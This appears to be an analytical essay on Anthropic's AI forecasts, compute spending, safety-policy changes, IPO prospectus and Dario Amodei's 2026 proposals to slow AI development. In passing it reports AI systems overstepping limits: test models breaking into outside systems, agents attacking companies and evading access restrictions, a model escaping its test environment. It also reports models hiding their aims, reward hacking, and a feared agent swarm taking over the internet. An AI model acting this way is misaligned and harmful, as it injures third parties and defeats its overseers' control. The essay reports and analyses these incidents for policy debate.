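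The reply also assumes that the other companies won't change their behaviour. If all the companies slowed down together and that brought the risk to 5%, a cut from 25% to 20% would look like a poor result. Marks stayed at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will lower the risk, but he says many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

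## How the forecasts shape Anthropic's strategy

Anthropic's founders started the company for much the same reason that Marks stays there. They expected others to build powerful AI with or without them, and thought they could make the outcome safer by taking part. Many of the company's later decisions follow from that belief combined with the forecast that powerful AI is close. Some of its conduct fits the forecasts much better than the rest.

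### The founding premise

In September 2026, Amodei described a choice he and his co-founders had faced since the beginning. If they didn't build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would control it, but building it too fast would be reckless. Their "middle way" was to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would also compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

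Anthropic published an early version of the premise in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. The company argued that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models. Because training them is extremely expensive, a company doing this research at the frontier also needs investors and customers.

A race to the top works only if rivals copy the careful company. They can easily copy a written policy, and Anthropic says it wants its approach to managing risk to be "exportable". OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published similar policies. But rivals have much less reason to copy a delay, because they may lose customers. Rivals can also influence the careful company, which must roughly match their pace if it has to stay at the front.

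### Ordering computing power before the revenue exists

In February 2026, Amodei explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as his forecasts seemed to justify. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide then how much computing power the company would have in 2027. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

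A company that trusted this curve could commit to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. Amodei said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. Plausible forecasting errors could leave a much larger shortfall. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the whole curve slipped by a year.

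The following example uses invented round numbers. A company with $20 billion in the bank must decide now how much computing power to pay for next year. Each $1 billion spent on computing power can support $1.5 billion of sales. Customers will want to spend $120 billion if powerful AI arrives on time, but only $12 billion if it arrives a year late.

| Order | AI on time | AI a year late |
|---|---|---|
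| $80 billion | Sells $120 billion, gains $40 billion | Sells $12 billion, loses $68 billion |
| $30 billion | Sells $45 billion, gains $15 billion | Sells $12 billion, loses $18 billion |

If AI is late, the small order leaves the company with $2 billion, but the large order bankrupts it. The large order has the higher average profit once the chance of AI arriving on time exceeds two-thirds. At 80%, it earns $18.4 billion on average, against $8.4 billion for the small one. But with the large order, the company would have a one-in-five chance of going bankrupt, and would then have no influence when AI arrived a year later. A chief executive can therefore be fairly confident about powerful AI and still order much less computing power than powerful AI would justify.

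Patel objected that he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses. If no company wanted to employ them, he said, they could start their own or do AI research. Amodei replied that income would lag behind invention, because even a brilliant new drug needs trials, approval and factories. He also doubted that a company would gain much more from $1 trillion of computing power a year than from $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

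Patel also pointed out that if powerful AI was one to three years away, even the slowest version seemed to call for $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. Amodei answered with figures for the whole industry. He estimated that it would build 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and expected that to triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year. This is a good answer for the industry but not for Anthropic, whose figures he declined to give. Patel concluded that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars in value were ten years away. Amodei rejected this and said he found it hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions in revenue before 2030.

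Anthropic's results since then show the danger of guessing too low. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. That is about $68 billion a year, whereas tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have produced a rate of only about $42 billion by the middle of that quarter. Anthropic has acknowledged that it underestimated how much computing power it would need, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

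In the simple model that Amodei gave Patel, a company that underestimates demand makes a larger profit, because customers use chips it had meant for research. Anthropic instead paid extra for more chips.

The same results also show why Amodei feared overestimating growth. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters but rose only 47% in the third, a pace that would multiply revenue about 4.6 times in a year. Amodei had said that a company that bought enough computing power for tenfold growth and got fivefold growth would go bankrupt.

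By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year, or about two-thirds of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mills notes that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Anthropic has therefore accepted a smaller version of the risk that Amodei described. It also has a large cash cushion, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion before the November share sale.

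These purchases fit Amodei's estimate in February that powerful AI had a roughly even chance of arriving within one to three years. They fit less well with what Anthropic told the White House in March 2025, that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. If Anthropic had fully trusted that date, it would probably have ordered more in 2025 and rented less at short notice in 2026.

### Why coding matters most

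If AI can automate AI research, a company should first train its models in the skills that research uses most. Amodei told Patel that AI research is a "superset" of coding. Some other parts were advancing more slowly, but he expected fast progress in coding to speed up the rest. Anthropic's timeline of its own work ends with a future stage called "closing the loop", dated "20XX?".

Coding would have been a sensible product even without the forecast, so it is hard to tell how much the forecast influenced this choice. A computer can check much of the output, and businesses spend far more on Claude for people who write code than for other staff. Amodei also says business customers are less fickle than consumers, which makes it safer to sign long contracts for chips. The commercial plan and the plan for faster research have so far required the same models, so Anthropic has rarely had to show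 which it values more.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. Setting dates for them would be difficult, because nobody knows when AI will be able to help someone make a biological weapon or do a researcher's whole job. The policy works equally well whether these abilities arrive in 2027 or 2035.

Anthropic also originally wrote that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards weren't ready, in a passage that PC Gamer quotes. This requirement was the part of the policy most likely to cost the company money, and Anthropic dropped it from Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

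*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the other changes. Some measures became recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from theft. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, which assess overall danger more fully than its earlier reports on individual models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes rules for outside review of these reports.

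In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one of the company's executives told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This follows from the founding premise. If Anthropic does good by being at the front, a promise that could make it fall behind might make the world less safe. But the same reasoning could justify dropping almost any expensive safeguard. Competition is also the main reason to make such a promise in advance, since a company with no rivals would be under much less pressure to skip a pause.

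Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. This damages the race to the top in particular, because rivals can copy Anthropic in backing away from a safety policy as easily as in adopting one.

If the forecasts are right, Anthropic gave up its strongest restraint, its promise to pause, shortly before it was most likely to need it. In January, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. The company dropped the promise in February. On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

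Its commitments to openness, by contrast, have grown stronger. METR could criticise the August risk report partly because Anthropic let it read the private version. In September, without waiting for other companies to agree, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic thus seems willing to let outsiders watch it whatever its rivals do, but not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from the share prospectus. Evaluators can discover whether Anthropic has broken a commitment, but they are less useful if it has dropped the most important ones.

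### Selling models while warning about them

Anthropic warns that AI may become catastrophically dangerous, yet it keeps releasing more capable models. Amodei explained most of the commercial reason to Patel. A company that used all its computing power for training would have no customers, so it could not raise money or buy the next year's chips. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Half of that computing power serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains the next model, so the company makes a $50 billion profit.

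On this account, Anthropic has to sell its current model to pay for the next one, which it needs to keep its influence. This makes the releases consistent with the warnings. But the argument applies just as well to every later model, so it doesn't help anyone decide which model would be too dangerous to release. Anthropic is supposed to use its safety policy to decide that, which is why weakening the policy mattered so much.

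*Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in the Patel interview that it is a struggle to reconcile safety with commercial pressure. The same month, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned and wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril", according to The State of AI.

### The 80% pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, in keeping with Amodei's forecast of enormous AI fortunes. The company also matches some donations by its staff. Rijo reports that the matching programme led to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

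The pledge is one of the clearest examples of behavior that matches a forecast. It would cost the founders most of their fortunes and bring them little obvious advantage beyond a better reputation. But it is still a promise, and its value will depend on when they give the money and to whom.

Amodei worries about concentrated wealth largely because it brings political influence, but the founders' pledge to give their shares away will not reduce their power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A company organised by the co-founders will hold the share, which gives them no claim on profits. They could donate every ordinary share they own and still have the same vote.

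### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. The risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills. In it, Anthropic warns of ordinary risks from competition and debt, but also of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says people within the company share this concern. The company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

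*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a mocking commentary on the company's prospectus, quotes a warning that flaws in today's models could pass into their successors. Favaro and Clark gave a similar warning in June. On other subjects, the prospectus and Amodei's essays differ in emphasis.

| Subject | Amodei's essays | The prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might take over the world, but "our odds are good" if people act carefully | AI could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention" |
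| Checking what models want | Researchers can look inside models for hidden faults | Models are getting better at hiding their aims, so measuring alignment may become harder |
| Safety and speed | Companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |
| Wealth and power | Taxes, philanthropy and limits on how governments and companies use AI | AI could concentrate both, within and between countries |
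| Cost of a catastrophe | Mass deaths or permanent dictatorship | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover it |

The prospectus is more pessimistic about measuring alignment than the January essay, in which Amodei was somewhat optimistic about new methods. This is partly because a company has a legal reason to list every risk in a prospectus but no similar duty to list reasons for hope. The length of the risk section is therefore weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

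Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down the danger. He finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. This would help it sell shares, because few investors want to hear that a company might give up profits.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. For example, the filing's warning about insurance means that one disaster could bankrupt the company, which matters to shareholders, but also that the victims might never receive compensation, which Anthropic had no need to discuss in a document for investors.

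The prospectus also sets out who would make decisions if powerful AI arrived. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, will choose a majority of the board. Anthropic says it created the Trust to help balance profit against its public purpose. The founders' vote covers most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If enough founders leave, the Trust will run the company.

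If the most important decisions about AI will be made in the next few years, as the forecasts suggest, it makes sense for this arrangement to protect them from shareholders who want faster growth. But Amodei lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse powerful AI, and the arrangement leaves seven founders and a few trustees largely in control of one of the leading companies. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to slow down would also have little power to make it do so.

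## From calling a slowdown untenable to asking for one

Amodei and his co-founders largely control any decision to slow Anthropic down. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, its rivals would build the same systems, and if every company in the democracies held back, autocracies would carry on. On 12 September, however, he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

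He changed his position in steps, and each time he pointed to something new.

| Date | What Amodei asked for | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Transparency laws and limits on chip exports | – |
| June 2026 | Mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a release | Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities |
| September 2026 | A slower pace, agreed between companies and then between countries | Faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in |
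| November 2026 | A law that can also block training, and that makes new models wait before they help build their successors | AI overtaking people in one field after another |

### Why transparency came first

In his June essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked lawmakers for so little until then. In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons, or behave dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written that early might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they have become hard to manage.

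He had learned the same lesson from Anthropic's own safety policy. If a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he says, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Changing a law is much harder than rewriting a company's own policy.

Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, first in California and New York and then, in early 2026, in Illinois. Amodei hoped that companies' disclosures would show lawmakers what to regulate later, and that limits on chip exports would meanwhile give democracies more time. In January he had said that stronger measures should depend on stronger evidence of danger, which left him room to change his mind.

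### Regulating AI like aircraft

By June, Amodei thought the evidence now existed, at least for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a leading model could endanger banks, infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and risks from AI acting on its own not long after. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

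A qualified outside tester would measure four risks in any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to those four risks and to add protections against political favouritism.

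The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a company can use a new AI model for its own research long before releasing it, whereas airlines don't carry passengers in a new aircraft until regulators approve it. A test before release could therefore come too late to prevent a loss of control inside the company or to slow automated research.

Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps "relatively soon". He advised against designing policy for that yet, but three months later he asked for a slowdown.

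The Trump administration was divided even over the milder plan. It publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", Axios reported in July, but officials privately admitted they couldn't leave the industry entirely alone. Fears about cyberattacks had already led them to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### The two reasons in the September essay

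On 28 July, more than 1,200 staff at AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. The statement, as quoted by Willison, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary. Six weeks later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown had become necessary.

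His first reason was that AI progress had accelerated since the summer, which METR's later findings at Anthropic support. The acceleration apparently surprised him, since he told CBS News that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. But it should not have surprised him much, because he had written in January that AI was already speeding up work on its successors.

The second reason was the Hugging Face break-in in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test. No one was hurt and the damage was small.

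Amodei thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried about what a more capable group with the same faults could do. He warned that within 6–12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will be able to handle tasks about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after twelve, so his assumption about capability is not far-fetched. But the warning also depends on how fast defenders improve, and in January he had said that they had a better chance of keeping up with cyberattacks than with biological ones.

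Amodei argued against dismissing the break-in as one company's failure. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one. At the time, he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly act by themselves or deceive anyone, so studying them to make future AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, have worrying faults that researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two of such research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

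This argument is fair for laboratory research, but it doesn't cover government. In June he had complained that Congress can take several years to act and that early policy efforts were at least a year behind the technology. A delay in 2023 would have given lawmakers some of that time, even if researchers had learned little from it.

### The three-part plan

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

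1. Each leading company admits embedded evaluators, the outside experts who check its safety work from within. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
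3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, but the second step is unlikely to work without them, because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to go slowly unless somebody can check it.

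The plan is milder than many of the headlines about it. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast". He repeated in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He has therefore kept his January view on stopping AI and changed his mind only about slowing it down.

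### Would rivals and autocracies carry on?

Amodei's January objection applies to his own plan. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem between companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the others do. A company may win customers by racing while its rivals wait, or lose them if it waits alone. Evaluators and common limits are supposed to remove the temptation to defect by exposing anyone who cheats. Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get all the developers to agree.

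China is the harder case. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. He also wants an extra year or two. These figures conflict unless China slows down too, since

new lead = old lead + delay to China − delay at home.

Suppose the United States leads China by 9 months and American companies slow down by 18. If nothing delays China, it ends up 9 months ahead. China would have to be delayed by 9 months for the two countries to draw level, and by 18 for the United States to keep its full lead. Without any delay to China, American companies could slow down by a few months and still be ahead, but not by the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

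He relies partly on chip controls to supply the missing months, and he backs three American bills to tighten them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers another answer to the January objection. Chinese companies learn partly by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and they may also steal algorithms. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy, so their progress would slow too. This seems right, but the effect would weaken as Chinese companies caught up, because they would depend less on copying.

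The remaining possibility is an agreement with China on limits that each side can verify. In November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't establish such limits. It may also be difficult to ask China for cooperation while denying it chips, and the September plan keeps the export controls. The Decoder had described the alliance of democracies in his June essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

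Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. That last question matters to both governments, because the more likely AI is to escape its builder's control, the less there is to gain by building it first, and the more reason China has to slow down for its own sake.

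### Responses to the call

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably within days. According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and "Washington called it a hoax".

Altman had already moved some way towards this position. After the Hugging Face break-in he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that companies had to coordinate to survive. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, recalled in *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal* (2026) that Hassabis had said before the essay that he would support a global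 pause if all frontier developers took part. All these statements depend on others slowing down too, so they give little sign of what any company would do alone.

In June, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had attacked an earlier suggestion from Anthropic. He mocked companies that warn about self-improving AI and "then race ahead anyway", and summed up their request as "you want the government to save us from… you". Sacks has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. His criticism that the companies were inconsistent was good in June. It is weaker against the September plan, which would limit Anthropic itself, but the company has kept building more capable models.

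Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. But he objected to letting the industry choose its own speed, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position. Amodei does propose that governments require embedded evaluators, which partly answers the question of who should be in charge.

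Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than pacing. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Some safety advocates also thought the plan was too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei as offering to slow to 50, but thought the only safe choice was to stop. After the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85.

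### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the September essay, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord calls for four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and company board oversight. It also leaves room for later legislation. The companies also agreed to guard against AI entering systems it should not, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

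The Accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, and in November he wrote that it had advocated similar measures across the industry. It does much less for the second step. Better controls might delay a model that failed an audit, but none of the Accord's terms limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the same day as the Accord.

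The first deadlines came on 3 December. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

### A speed limit for self-improvement

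On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally, and the government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. This closes the gap in the June proposal, which concentrated on release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

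The newest idea was a waiting period of 60–90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and said that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, although he considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

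Anthropic immediately adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, during which it can use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 and 60–90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

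A rough calculation shows how much time the waits would buy. Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, Claude needs six more generations to reach the level he fears. The company could go on working with its older model during each wait, so it would lose only part of the time. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays the work by

w × (1 − 1/r) days.

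| Wait for each model | Six waits in total | Actual delay if each model doubles the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's own rule would cause a delay of about six weeks. Even the longest wait Amodei wants the law to require would cause a delay of about nine months, less than the year or two he hopes to gain. The delays would be longer if each new model were a much bigger improvement, but they could never exceed the figures in the middle column.

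### Has any company slowed down?

OpenAI stopped some of its training before Amodei published his September essay. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced a pause. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing its frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that OpenAI later disclosed a pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable model, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These may be separate pauses or parts of one. They followed a series of incidents, including one in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and leaked users' images. OpenAI still had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, available by November.

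Anthropic's delay is different because, Amodei says, no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens already moved, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that catch misuse. Previously, Anthropic had been more willing to let outsiders monitor it than to slow down alone, so this is a real change. But Amodei calls the steps experiments, which leaves the company free to drop them.

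Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei argues, but it is small compared with the acceleration he is worried about. If Anthropic improves its models at twice the old pace but makes no progress for six weeks of the year, the other 46 weeks still bring as much progress as 92 weeks used to, about 1.8 times the old annual rate. The delay affects only one stage of work on one model, so it probably slows progress less than this.

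Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have contributed. If that reaction is typical, a short delay may cost a company less than its executives fear.

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal of their own. Altman wrote, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The limits would rise as people became more confident in safety measures. OpenAI did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits, and it gave governments no role.

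OpenAI suggested the limits might use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore stay under the limit and still become much more capable. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

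## The charge of hype and fear-mongering

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had kept warning about AI even when critics accused the company of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. These accusations rest on different facts, and some contradict each other. For example, a company can't exaggerate a danger to sell software and play it down in the same statement.

| Accusation | What we should see if it is true |
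|---|---|
| The warnings are advertising | Anthropic sounds more alarming when it wants customers or money |
| Anthropic wants rules that hold back its rivals | Its proposals cost rivals more than they cost Anthropic |
| Language models can't become powerful AI | Progress levels off, especially on long or unfamiliar tasks |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Anthropic's proposals neglect the harms that AI already does |
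| The leaders understate the danger, or build the thing anyway | They sound more worried in private and drop safeguards that cost them money |

### Fear as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. A company that hopes to be worth a trillion dollars has to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, he reasons, and few things sound more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, adds that insiders who warn of extinction are also claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

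Amodei denies that his warnings are a sales technique. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) quotes him as saying that he discusses remedies in every interview, but that people see only three-second clips on social media.

Serazio explains how a warning could help sales, but not why a company would choose a warning over a promise. An AI that could cure most diseases would be about as impressive as one that could wipe out civilisation, and promising one would not frighten anyone. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for his early work on the methods behind modern AI, thinks Amodei is "deluded" about the danger. But he also calls talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

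The timing of Amodei's warnings only partly fits the charge. Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that both Amodei and Altman softened their message about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares. Yet in June, a few weeks after his hopeful remarks about the Jevons paradox, Amodei repeated to ABC News that unemployment could reach 10–20%. His warnings about catastrophe also grew more alarming as the share sale approached. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Moreno, a Republican senator, had criticised Amodei's "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing".

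Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, found that Anthropic's share prospectus discusses existential risk briefly and that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. If fear attracted investors, the prospectus would have been the best place to use it, but Anthropic apparently expected talk of existential risk to put them off.

The claim that warnings help the companies, whatever the motive, is harder to dismiss. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He says investors put in billions more each time someone predicts doom. But Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, which would have attracted investors anyway, and Marcus doesn't separate the two effects.

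### Jack Clark's speech and David Sacks's reply

The charge of regulatory capture became prominent after Clark gave a speech in Berkeley, which he published in *Import AI 431* on 13 October 2025 (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But when we turn on the light, he said, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

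Clark's evidence was more ordinary than his "creature" metaphor. In 2016 he and Amodei had written about a program learning to play a boat-racing game. It scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same target than by finishing the race, so it kept circling, even though the boat repeatedly caught fire. Clark thinks that a chatbot can go wrong in the same way when its training rewards something that only roughly matches being helpful. He also said that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of recognising its own situation. He added in a later note that his argument did not depend on whether AI is conscious. The "creature" was therefore a stronger image than he needed, and using it made him easier to accuse of fear-mongering.

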